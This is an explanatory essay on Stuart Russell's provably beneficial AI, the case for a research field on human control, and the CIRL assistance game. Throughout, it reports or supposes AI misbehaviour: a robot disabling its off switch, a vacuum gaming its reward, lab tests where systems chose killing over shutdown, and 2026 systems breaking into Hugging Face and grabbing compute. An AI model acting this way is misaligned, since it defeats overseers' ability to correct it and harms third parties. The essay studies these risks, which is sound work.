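# Provably beneficial AI and the case for a research field devoted to human control

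## What is wrong with giving a machine a fixed objective?

Provably beneficial AI is an approach to artificial intelligence that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has developed with colleagues since about 2016. It aims to build a machine whose design guarantees, under stated assumptions, that people can expect it to serve their preferences. The approach responds to a worry about human control, meaning people's lasting ability to direct, correct and stop the AI systems they use. Most AI research has assumed that a person first specifies what the machine should achieve and the machine then works out how. Russell thinks this arrangement becomes more dangerous as machines grow more capable, and that a machine should instead start out unsure of what people want and learn it from them.

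The argument uses a few ideas from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. The example of a household robot that cleans the floors and fetches coffee will illustrate them.

### Agents, rewards and beliefs

In AI an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, from a thermostat to a corporation. A rational agent picks the action with the best expected result. To make that exact, give every outcome a number, its utility, which records how desirable the outcome is. The expected utility of an action a is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

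EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

Suppose the robot has a low battery and a kitchen to clean. If it starts at once, it has a 70% chance of finishing (utility 10) and a 30% chance of running out of power on the floor, where somebody will trip over it (utility −20). The expected utility is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it charges first, it will certainly finish, but an hour late (utility 6), so an agent that maximises expected utility charges first.

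*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces the idea back to Aristotle's remark that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. In the seventeenth century, Antoine Arnauld proposed weighting outcomes by their probability. In the twentieth, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that any agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One condition is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

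Housework involves a long series of choices, each of which changes what the robot can do next. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which has a set of states (where the robot is, where the dirt is, how much charge remains) and a set of actions. A transition rule T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the next, and so on.

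Reward and utility differ here. Driving to the charger earns the robot no reward, but being charged has high utility because the utility of a state counts all the rewards still to come. The designer writes a short reward function, and the utilities are calculated from it.

Unlike an agent in an MDP, an agent in a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, can't see the whole state and has to infer it from evidence. Suppose the guest-room door is shut, and past weeks suggest a 30% probability of dirt behind it. The robot has a dust sensor that fires 80% of the time outside a dirty room and 20% of the time outside a clean one. If the sensor fires, Bayes's rule raises the probability of dirt to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 63%. The probabilities that the agent updates in this way are called its belief, and it uses them to choose its actions. Information is therefore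 valuable even when gathering it earns no reward in itself, since a look behind the door may save the robot a wasted trip.

Mathematically, the hidden part of the state can be a fact about the owner, such as whether she still needs the papers on her study floor, just as it can be a fact about dust. According to Russell, AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that machines must be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of their actions, but continued to assume that machines know the objective perfectly.

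### The standard model

In what Russell calls the standard model, people fix the objective and build a machine that optimises it. The objective may be a destination for a route-finder or a reward function for a system that learns by trial and error. Control theorists who minimise cost functions and economists who maximise welfare work in the same way. Russell accepts that the method has had successes, including the programs that beat the world champions at chess and Go. But the rules of Go determine who has won, so the designer can state the objective completely.

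A house has no such rules. The owner of a cleaning robot wants clean floors, but also an unharmed cat, quiet during her phone call, and many other things she would think to mention only after the robot had got one wrong. Russell argues that outside the laboratory there is "very little chance" that people can specify their objectives completely and correctly. He traces the mistake to how AI researchers defined machine intelligence. Humans are intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives, and researchers applied the same definition to machines and *their* objectives. In his 2020 talk *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, Russell said that we need machines whose actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives. A machine that fits the first definition also fits the second only if its objective accurately matches what people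 want.

Wiener (1960) warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that if we cannot efficiently interfere with a machine once we have started it, we need to make certain beforehand that the goal we give it is "the purpose which we really desire". Norbert Wiener was an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. One of his examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

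*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which formally defined Russell's proposal, opens with Wiener's sentence but omits its middle. In the omitted part, Wiener explains that people cannot interfere because the machine's action is so fast and irrevocable that they lack the data to step in before it is complete. His warning therefore combines two conditions, a wrong purpose and a machine too quick to correct, and without the second a wrong purpose is mostly a nuisance.

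The stock example of a wrong purpose is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved when his food turned to gold too. Russell and Norvig (1995) warn in a footnote in *Artificial Intelligence*, the field's standard textbook, that "you often get what you ask for". Their technical counterpart to Midas is a vacuum cleaner. If its designer measures success by the amount of dirt cleaned up, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a later version in which the robot dumps its own dirt.

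### What extra capability does to a flawed objective

A household vacuuming robot earns one point for each unit of dirt it picks up. It picks up one unit per step, the floor has ten units, and the discount factor is γ = 0.99. Cleaning the house once and stopping is worth about 9.6 points. Cleaning the house, emptying the bag onto the floor in a single step, and repeating this forever is worth about 91. A robot unable to empty its bag would earn only the 9.6 points and leave the house clean. With the same reward function, the more capable robot produces the worse result.

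Russell sees the same pattern in social media. A system that maximises clicks may begin by learning what people like. A stronger one may do better by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. Russell's slide reads, "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" He infers this from the incentive and offers no measurement of the effect there.

Rewarding clean floors instead of collected dirt would stop the vacuum cleaner's trick, but the objective would still ignore the cat and the phone call. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this more ordinary problem, an objective that is correct but incomplete.

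The model describes the world with L numbers, one for each attribute that a person cares about. In a household, these might be clean floors, prompt coffee, quiet, and undisturbed papers. Her utility U rises with each attribute, but she cannot have unlimited amounts of everything, because a constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states s are possible. C also rises with each attribute, so every improvement uses up some shared stock of time, space or energy. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The person can change the world only through a robot. The objective she gives it, called the proxy, includes only J < L of the attributes and rises with each one it includes. The robot moves the world continuously through possible states and eventually raises the proxy to its highest possible value. The model assumes nothing else about how the robot works.

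Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. Suppose the proxy omits quiet, and quiet settles above its minimum. The robot could then give up a little quiet and use the freed resources to make the floors cleaner. That would raise the proxy, so the world had not yet reached its final state. The robot sacrifices quiet only because quiet uses resources without raising the proxy.

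Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this need not be a bad outcome, since some people would trade all their quiet for a clean enough floor. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the trade must end badly. For every level of utility u, the set of possible states worth at least u to the person has to be compact, that is, closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than u. If this condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings the person's utility down to u or below, however low u is, provided that an attribute the proxy leaves out has enough room to fall. If it fails, a robot can push some incomplete proxy to the limit while the person's utility keeps returning to a fixed level. The condition typically holds because of diminishing returns, meaning that the more of an attribute the person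 already has, the less utility she gains from spending further resources on it.

Their worked example is a system that recommends content online. It has four attributes (ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being). Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. If the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, utility is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the proxy rises throughout. Utility rises at first, reaching 20 when all four attributes are at 5, but then falls to about 14, with revenue and engagement near 7.1 each and the other two at zero.

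A designer who looked only at the first half of that path, or who tested a weaker system that never got past the peak, would think the objective was good. In this model, a more capable robot can travel further along the path, so an incomplete objective can work well for years and then fail when somebody improves the optimiser. In the recommender example, the person loses only a few points, because the robot gains nothing by pushing an attribute below zero. The unlimited loss in the theorem requires an attribute that can get far worse while still releasing resources.

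The model is also very simple, with one person who knows exactly what she wants, a single pool of resources, and a robot that pursues its objective as far as it can. The paper leaves uncertain preferences, human irrationality and groups of people to later work. Whether a real system meets the conditions is an open question in each case. But the result undercuts the natural assumption that an objective covering most of what matters will deliver most of the value.

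Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider remedies. A robot that holds every unmentioned attribute constant avoids this damage, but that is hard to do when the attributes are many and nobody has listed them. Alternatively, the person can revise the proxy regularly, each time naming the attributes where resources currently do her the most good. Her utility then improves at least until the leading attributes matter equally, provided that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time she takes to react. The proof thus uses Wiener's point about speed as a premise. The remedy also requires that the robot not obstruct her when she tries to change its objective or turn it off.

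### Why almost any goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

Omohundro and Russell both argue that a capable robot would try to stop people from turning it off. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, including self-protection, "unless explicitly counteracted". His example was a chess-playing robot, which he chose because it sounds harmless. He summarized the reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). If the goal is to play good chess, and a robot that is off plays no chess, then the robot should try to keep people from turning it off. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell (2017) made the same point about a robot sent to get coffee: "it is hard to fetch the coffee if you are dead".

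A robot with a fixed objective can have reason to disable its off switch even if it has no survival instinct. Suppose a household robot gains 10 units of utility from delivering a cup of coffee. There is a 20% chance that its owner will switch it off on the way, and disabling the switch beforehand would use up 1 unit. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8, while disabling it gives 10 − 1 = 9, so the robot disables it. In general, it will do so whenever pV > c, where p is the probability of shutdown, V is the value of finishing the task and c is the utility lost by preventing the shutdown. For a floor-cleaning robot that cannot reach its own switch, c is effectively infinite, but it falls as machines become more capable. In a 1951 radio address, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic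 moments. Russell concludes that it would be a mistake to rely on the switch with a superintelligent machine.

Self-protection is one of several such instrumental goals, which are useful for achieving nearly any other goal. Acquiring resources is another, since more resources help a chess robot play better chess. The robot also has a reason to resist changes to its goal, because a changed goal would mean less chess. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy requires a person to make just such a change. Harm to bystanders again results from what the objective leaves out. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), published on Omohundro's website, notes that a simple chess utility function gives no negative weight to murder.

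Omohundro exempts "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, from the argument. The conclusion also depends on the machine maximising expected utility, modelling its own off-switch and having some means of acting on it. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, gives a reason to expect advanced machines to maximise expected utility. An agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. If it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, it will drive in circles. A system able to improve itself would have an incentive to remove such inconsistencies. This is a theoretical prediction, and a designer who doubts that training produces such consistent preferences could dispute it.

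Penalizing a robot for touching its off switch does not guarantee that its owner can turn it off. The penalty is one more clause in a written objective, and the robot could comply with it while preventing shutdown by locking the owner out of the kitchen. Russell compares the search for enforceable restrictions of this sort to trying to write tax law without loopholes when the tax evaders are superintelligent.

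### Russell's three principles

Russell's own answer is to stop putting a finished objective into the machine. He set out three principles for doing so in his book *Human Compatible: AI and the Problem of Control* (2019):

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

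Russell's 2017 essay has an earlier version of the first principle, which refers to human "values" rather than preferences and adds that the machine has no purpose of its own and no innate desire to protect itself. By preferences he means how a person ranks whole possible futures, including gambles between them, so the term covers far more than tastes. The principle does not require the machine to copy its owner's desires. A robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee itself.

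The second principle departs from the standard model, and Russell thinks it in a way sidesteps Wiener's problem, since nobody has to specify the right purpose in advance. The machine instead has to learn the purpose from a person's behaviour, which for Russell includes choices, commands, requests, permissions and even inaction. He and his colleagues turned the principles into a formal game in which the person and the machine share one reward function that only the person knows at the start. "Provably" refers to theorems about that game.

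Russell argues that uncertainty about the objective matters when a machine can get further evidence. Where nothing can resolve the uncertainty, he accepts that the machine can average the possible objectives, weighted by probability, and pursue the average as a fixed objective. In the example of the papers on the study floor, the robot gives a 60% probability to their being rubbish, in which case throwing them out has a value of 2, and a 40% probability to the owner's needing them, in which case it has a value of −20. The expected value of throwing them out is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 20 = −6.8, so a robot that cannot find out more leaves them there. If it can ask her, and the interruption has a value of −0.5, it will throw them out only when she agrees. The expected value is then 0.6 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.7, so asking is the best action. A robot with the average built in as its fixed objective would never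 ask, because nothing the owner could tell it would change its reward.

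## Does keeping AI under human control need a research field of its own?

In a 1951 talk in Manchester, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing imagined a machine that would learn from experience. A schoolmaster who didn't know how it worked would teach it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. Turing expected such machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long. Because they would not die and could become smarter by talking to one another, he thought people should expect them to take control at some stage. He ended the talk there and proposed no research on how to prevent this.

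In November 2026 Russell told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that he usually frames the problem of keeping AI under human control as how to "retain power forever over entities more powerful than human beings", and that in this form it seems extraordinarily difficult to solve. Part of the difficulty comes from the meaning of "power", which Russell's 2022 essay defines, in the standard model, as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. If a machine has that ability and pursues something incompatible with what people want, people cannot have it too. They can either keep the machine weaker than themselves or make sure that its objectives do not conflict with theirs. Russell works on the objectives because a weaker machine is less useful.

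The argument that this work needs a research field of its own has four premises:

1. AI may come to exceed human abilities.
2. Control does not come with capability. A system that can do more is not for that reason easier to direct, correct or stop.
3. People must solve the problem before it becomes urgent.
4. Ordinary AI research has only weak incentives to solve it.

### What "control" means

By "control", most writers on AI risk mean control over the machines. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that people care more about achieving their own aims. They point out that a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens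 whatever anyone does, and a gambler does not control a lottery that she wins by luck.

A person or organisation needs four things to be in control. They must be able to set and change their goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which cyberneticians call requisite variety. And if they work through others, those others' goals must fit their own. Control also depends on whose control is being considered, since a company may be in control of a situation when its customers are not.

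Being able to control a machine is different from being able to achieve one's aims. Suppose the owner of a household robot can stop it whenever she likes, but after twenty years of its cooking she can no longer make dinner herself. If the robot breaks down, she will have very little control over what she eats, despite having had full control over the robot. An airline passenger, by contrast, has no control over the pilot but can reliably get to Lisbon.

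Russell worries about both a fast and a slow loss of human control. In the fast version, which he described to NDTV, machines come to treat people as a threat and act against them. The slow version could happen even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked. Office workers, governments and universities teach AI systems to do their work, and people gradually lose the abilities they would need to take it back.

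The broader definition makes it harder to argue for a new field. Chin and colleagues count courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence as a loss of control, and they note that such losses require nothing like superintelligence and have long been possible. Lawyers, engineers and management scholars already study these kinds of failures. They have had much less reason to study how to direct, correct and stop a system more capable than the people in charge of it, so the case for a separate field is stronger when control is defined this narrowly.

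### AI may come to exceed human abilities

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) argues only that the probability of human-level AI is not negligible, without forecasting that it will arrive. As a caution against ruling it out, the paper cites the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent scientist can be wrong about what is impossible, but it does not show that AI will succeed, since one could collect as many stories about technologies that never arrived.

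Russell made a better argument in 2022. He said nobody could have evidence that the laws of physics rule out an arrangement of atoms that outperforms the human brain. He did not think general-purpose AI was close, and he thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs in areas including language understanding and long-term decision-making. He also did not expect AI to overtake people at a single moment, because its abilities are uneven. A chess program, for example, plans very well but cannot remember at all.

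In November 2026 he told NDTV that AI systems were already better mathematicians than all the mathematics professors. The interview followed news that a researcher at the AI company Anthropic had solved a famous open problem with its Claude model. His comparison is sweeping, and mathematics suits machines unusually well because a computer can check a proof. Still, this premise now needs less defence than the others.

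### Control does not come with capability

Russell argues that human intelligence gives humans power over chimpanzees, so something more intelligent than humans would have power over humans. He told NDTV in September 2026 that chimpanzees could not say how humans might make them extinct, because they cannot comprehend things like nuclear weapons.

The analogy is imperfect because chimpanzees did not design human beings, whereas people choose how to build their machines. That could be a decisive advantage if people knew which choices to make. Greater capability may even help, since a robot that understands its owner's instructions will make fewer silly mistakes. But a robot may understand what its owner wants and still not pursue it.

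Russell and colleagues list control as a separate engineering problem from verification (proving that a system meets its formal requirements), validity (ensuring that a system that meets them does not behave badly anyway) and security against intruders. They sum up control with the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" Even a self-driving car must be able to return control to the driver in time for the driver to react. Control is harder with very capable systems because, as Omohundro argued, a system choosing the best way to finish a task will avoid being stopped. Researchers call a system without this tendency corrigible, and in 2015 Russell and colleagues thought work on such systems looked tractable.

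In a February 2026 interview with The Indian Express, *'AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct'*, Russell cited laboratory tests in which AI systems chose to kill a human being rather than switch themselves off. He attributed this to companies training AI to imitate people, since a strong desire to survive drives much of human behaviour. A system that had copied this desire would have it whatever its task, unlike the coffee robot, which protects itself only in order to deliver the coffee. Russell did not name the tests, and what a model chooses in an invented dilemma is weak evidence of what it would do outside one. If he is right about the cause, though, the same training data produces both capability and self-protection, so making AI more capable will not also bring it under human control.

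### People must solve the problem before it becomes urgent

Time's profile *Stuart Russell* retells a story in which aliens email humanity to warn that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years. They get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

Critics call the worry premature, and some have compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In his 2017 slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell replies that a better comparison is spending billions on moving humanity to Mars with no plan for what to breathe. He also asks exactly when people should start to worry if an asteroid were due to hit the Earth in 2066.

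The argument in the research priorities is about insurance. A homeowner pays a modest premium although her house will probably never burn down. By the same logic, research that costs c is worth funding if

p × r × L > c

where L is the size of the possible loss, p is its probability without the research, and r is the fraction of that probability that the research removes. If the loss were worth $100 trillion and both p and r were 1%, anything up to $10 billion would be a good buy.

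The weak point is r. Unlike an insurance policy, which pays out when the house burns down, research done decades early may be about the wrong kind of machine. In 2022 Russell thought AI would probably return within a decade from end-to-end deep learning, in which a large network learns the whole task from data, to systems with modular parts that have clear meanings. That decade is not over, but in early 2026 he was describing systems that imitate people and whose workings nobody understands. Theory about machines with explicit objectives may not apply to them.

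Waiting is also risky. Russell expects that a capable system planning a catastrophe would plan an irreversible one, since governments would shut down the AI industry after anything less. This is speculation about machines that do not exist yet, but if he is right, nobody would have a chance to learn from the first failure. The objection that the field is premature is also weaker than it was. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) cites a comparison with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safeguards for research on recombinant DNA. The dangers they discussed were overwhelmingly immediate, whereas human-level AI then seemed at least fifteen years away, and most of those years have now passed.

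### Ordinary AI research has weak incentives to solve it

In Edge's *Defining Intelligence*, Russell wonders why his colleagues do not ask how to make sure that more capable AI turns out well. He suggests that the reason might be inertia, or that he might be mistaken about how serious the problem is. Money is another possible reason. In his 2022 essay, he calculates that if general-purpose AI gave everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living, the extra income would have a present value of $13.5 quadrillion, and there is no comparable financial reward for building AI that reliably lets people switch it off.

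But Russell has also argued nearly the opposite. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he predicted a "values industry" with a huge economic incentive to get human values right, because people would stop buying domestic robots if even one or two cooked the family cat for dinner. In 2026 he made the same point about air travel, which he said would not exist if people thought aeroplanes were unsafe.

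This pressure is real when customers can see the failure, blame the seller and survive to buy something else. It is weaker when most of the damage falls on other people. Suppose a company would gain 10 units by releasing a system now, with a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the company 500 (everything it owns) and everybody else 100,000. The company's expected loss is 5, so it expects a net gain of 5 and releases the system. The expected loss to everybody else is 1,000, but the company has no financial reason to count it.

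It is also unclear whether the safety work that companies do pay for will help with later systems. In the Quanta interview, Russell asked whether more intelligent systems will continue to behave well once some intelligent systems do, or whether each improvement will require a more exact account of human values. He said that he did not know. If the good behaviour carries over, ordinary product development will solve most of the problem and a separate field will have little to add. If it does not, companies could spend heavily on well-behaved products and still be unprepared for more intelligent systems. The premise therefore holds only for failures that mainly harm outsiders or that appear only in systems more capable than the ones on sale.

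### How the field formed

In 2008–09 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. The panelists doubted that an intelligence explosion, in which machines redesign themselves to become more and more intelligent, would happen. They still wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do.

Some of that research was already under way outside the universities. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where Eliezer Yudkowsky had developed the idea of "Friendly AI", issued a technical agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. The institute's reports from that year deal with problems such as how a machine can learn what people value, how it should treat logical claims it has not yet proved, and how a machine that modifies itself can reason reliably about its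 successors.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, reached a much larger audience in the same year with his book *Superintelligence*. His best-known example is a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole planet into them. The book also sorts methods of control into two groups. Capability control limits what a machine can do, for instance by confining it or adding an off switch, while motivational control shapes what it tries to do. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) reports general agreement that capability control is at best temporary. Russell's proposal is a form of motivational control.

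In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and more than 8,000 people signed it. The entrepreneur Elon Musk, one of the signatories, offered money for research, and Quanta Magazine reported that about 300 groups had applied for it by the end of March. The research priorities published with the letter cite Bostrom's book and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agenda, which brought these ideas into the mainstream AI literature.

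According to Eden, an American think tank called Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites", and much of the public argument was about whether to have the debate at all. Eden had organised conference sessions on the subject in 2009 and 2010 and found no participant who thought that people should ignore the risks, but those who choose to attend such sessions are hardly a fair sample of AI researchers.

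Russell started the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016 to turn AI research in general towards provably beneficial systems. His *Human Compatible* followed in 2019. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) valued the book partly as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing about. *Superintelligence* had served the same purpose, but its author was a philosopher, whereas Russell co-wrote the leading AI textbook. Russell later founded the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

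By 2020, AI safety and security research was producing hundreds of papers and books a year, by Yampolskiy's estimate. Companies that build AI have since taken up the subject. Chin and colleagues found that Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI all address loss of control in their safety policies. In September 2026, Russell told NDTV that more than 1,000 researchers at leading AI companies had signed a letter warning of an enormous risk to humanity. However, signing a letter does not create a research programme, and a company's safety policy may do little to fund one.

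### A separate discipline, or part of what AI means?

Russell thinks being beneficial should be part of what counts as success in AI, not the concern of a permanent speciality. In his 2017 slides, he observes that a civil engineer says "I design bridges" and not "I design bridges that don't fall down", since staying up is part of what makes something a bridge. In his 2022 essay, he calls for redefining the field itself. Researchers would have to remove the assumption of a fixed objective from search, planning, reinforcement learning and the other areas of AI, and then rebuild each one.

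A sceptic can use the bridge comparison to argue against a separate field. If engineers make bridges safe as a matter of course, AI engineers will presumably do the same with AI. The novelist Isaac Asimov took roughly this view of his fictional robots. Eden quotes his remark that safeguards apply "as a matter of course, to every tool that human beings use", like the handle on a hammer.

The reply is that a bridge engineer knows what counts as failure, because she can write down the load the bridge must carry and calculate whether it will. Russell and colleagues explain that AI is harder because traditional software is correct or incorrect relative to a known machine, whereas a robot works in surroundings its designers only partly know. Even a perfect proof that the robot meets its specification wouldn't show that the specification was any good, and nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial"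 to check it against. Ordinary engineering can take over once somebody has developed the missing theory.

A separate field is therefore compatible with Russell's definition, at least for a time. Specialists can work out what it would mean to build AI that stays under control, and everyone else can then adopt their findings as normal practice. The danger of a separate field is that other AI researchers come to see control as the specialists' job, so if the specialists disband too early, there may be nobody working on it.

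### Objections to having the field at all

Research on future machines could draw limited attention and money away from the harm that AI does now. Russell responds by discussing both. In the February 2026 interview he moved from a lawsuit over a child's suicide, which he said an AI system had encouraged, to the risk of human extinction. The 2015 research priorities start with unemployment, privacy, liability and autonomous weapons. Some present harms are also small failures of control. Chin and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that offered customers discounts against company policy, and systems that wrongly flagged Dutch benefits applicants for fraud. But the overlap is only partial. A theorem about superintelligent machines doesn't help someone who has lost her benefits, so a funder with one grant to give must still choose between present harms and future risks.

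Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks the field has skipped a step. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is not in a class of unsolvable problems before they invest in solving it, but he knows of no proof or rigorous argument that people can control a highly capable machine, even in principle. He argues that they cannot control one fully and can at best hope for safer AI, which he considers inadequate when humanity's survival is at stake.

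He also quotes Yudkowsky, who accepts that the problem may be unsolvable but wants people to study it in detail before they say so. A claim of impossibility covers every design that anyone will ever think of, so a single working design would refute it. Yudkowsky distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from the feeling that "I can't see any way to do that". Finding out whether a problem is solvable is also research, so Yampolskiy's complaint is a reason to have the field, though perhaps with different priorities. His verdict concerns the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He grants that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses and that some types of control may be possible in certain situations, and many useful systems lie between that program and a self-improving superintelligence.

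Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar of philosophy and neuroscience, takes Yampolskiy's conclusion further. In a Scientific American opinion piece, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, he argues that any solution will be only probabilistic and that a superintelligent machine will exploit its smallest flaw. He also argues that safety research lets developers carry on, believing that someone will find a solution in time. Hunt wants a global pause instead. When he put the problem to Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, Leike replied that there are no perfect solutions in the real world, only ones that are good enough or not good enough. Yampolskiy told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to 2%, but Hunt thought a rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely.

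Hunt's claim depends on how people react to safety research as well as on the size of that chance. Suppose that without a safety field there is a 50% chance that somebody builds a dangerous system, and a 10% chance of disaster if they do. The overall risk is 5%. If safety research cuts the 10% to 8%, the overall risk falls to 4%. But if it also reassures enough people to raise the chance of building the system to 70%, the overall risk rises to 5.6%. Hunt offers no evidence that safety research has affected the pace of development that much. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build these systems whether or not anybody reassures them. But the objection does count against research that makes AI easier to sell without making it much easier to control.

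### The incidents of 2026 and Russell's policy position

In September 2026 Russell gave NDTV an example of a company losing control of its AI. OpenAI's systems had broken into another company, Hugging Face, and stolen information. They had also tried to take over OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

Russell did not say what the systems were trying to achieve. Computing power is useful for nearly any task, so a system could try to seize it, as Omohundro predicted, without ill will towards people.

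If Russell's account is accurate, the incident is good evidence that making AI more capable does not automatically make it controllable, and that a leading company's ordinary engineering does not yet ensure control. It is weaker evidence for his darker predictions, because a break-in and a theft do not show that a system regards people as a threat or wants to survive. People were also able to discuss the incident and learn from it, so at least some failures give warning.

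In February, Russell gave The Indian Express a short list of plainly unacceptable AI behaviour that included breaking into other computer systems, uncontrolled self-replication and advising terrorists on biological weapons. He would require companies to show that a system will not do these things before they switch it on. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Russell compared this to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted a barrier that a company could pass only by demonstrating that its system had the necessary safety properties, as makers of aircraft and medicines must do for their products. He thought Amodei was really asking for this too.

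If companies had to demonstrate that an AI system was safe before selling it, they would have to pay for the research needed to do so. At present, this rule would amount to a moratorium, because Russell says that companies do not know how to make a safe system. Nobody understands the inner workings of current systems, so in his view a proof could establish only that a system is unsafe. He thinks the moratorium could be very short if somebody found a safe design quickly.

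Russell also wants the United States, China and other countries to agree on minimum standards, because a system that escapes one company's control endangers everybody. He cites the international ban on CFCs, the refrigerant gases that were destroying the ozone layer, as a precedent. Refrigerator manufacturers could switch to other gases, but by Russell's own account AI companies have no safe design to switch to, so a comparable ban would keep their most capable systems off the market until researchers found one.

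## How does an assistance game work?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named their 2016 game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), after an older technique they wanted to improve on. Later papers usually call it an assistance game.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward function that would explain a person's behaviour, assuming that the person acts optimally or nearly so. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learning Go, for example, starts with a reward and looks for the behaviour that earns the most of it. A LessWrong retrospective, *Post mortem-ing My Earliest ML Research Paper, 7 Years Later*, describes a naive plan inspired by IRL, which was to extract a reward function from a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and train an AI to maximise it.

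Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in this idea. One is that the robot would want coffee for itself. They avoid this by giving the robot a single permanent objective, to maximise its owner's reward. Watching the owner changes only the robot's estimate of that reward.

The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is the assumption that she acts efficiently. Someone making coffee efficiently takes the tin from the front of the cupboard, so a robot watching her never learns where she keeps the spare. She also takes the pot off the hotplate in time, so the robot never learns what to do when somebody forgets. A good teacher would show it both, and a good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does and practise under supervision, making a few bad cups along the way. Plain IRL allows none of this, because the person only performs the task and the robot only watches.

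### The definition

A CIRL game has two players, a human H and a robot R. It extends the Markov decision process to two players, one of whom knows something that the other does not. Its parts are:

- S, the set of world states, such as where the dirt is and what is on the stove.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot. These can differ, since only one of them may be able to reach the top shelf.
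- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions.
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, fixes what the human wants.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward function that the two players share.
- P₀(s₀, θ), a prior probability distribution over the starting state and θ.
- γ, the discount factor.

The game begins when s₀ and θ are drawn from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but the human and the robot both know P₀. At each step, they look at the current state and choose their actions at the same time. Each then sees what the other did, both receive the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and the world moves to its next state.

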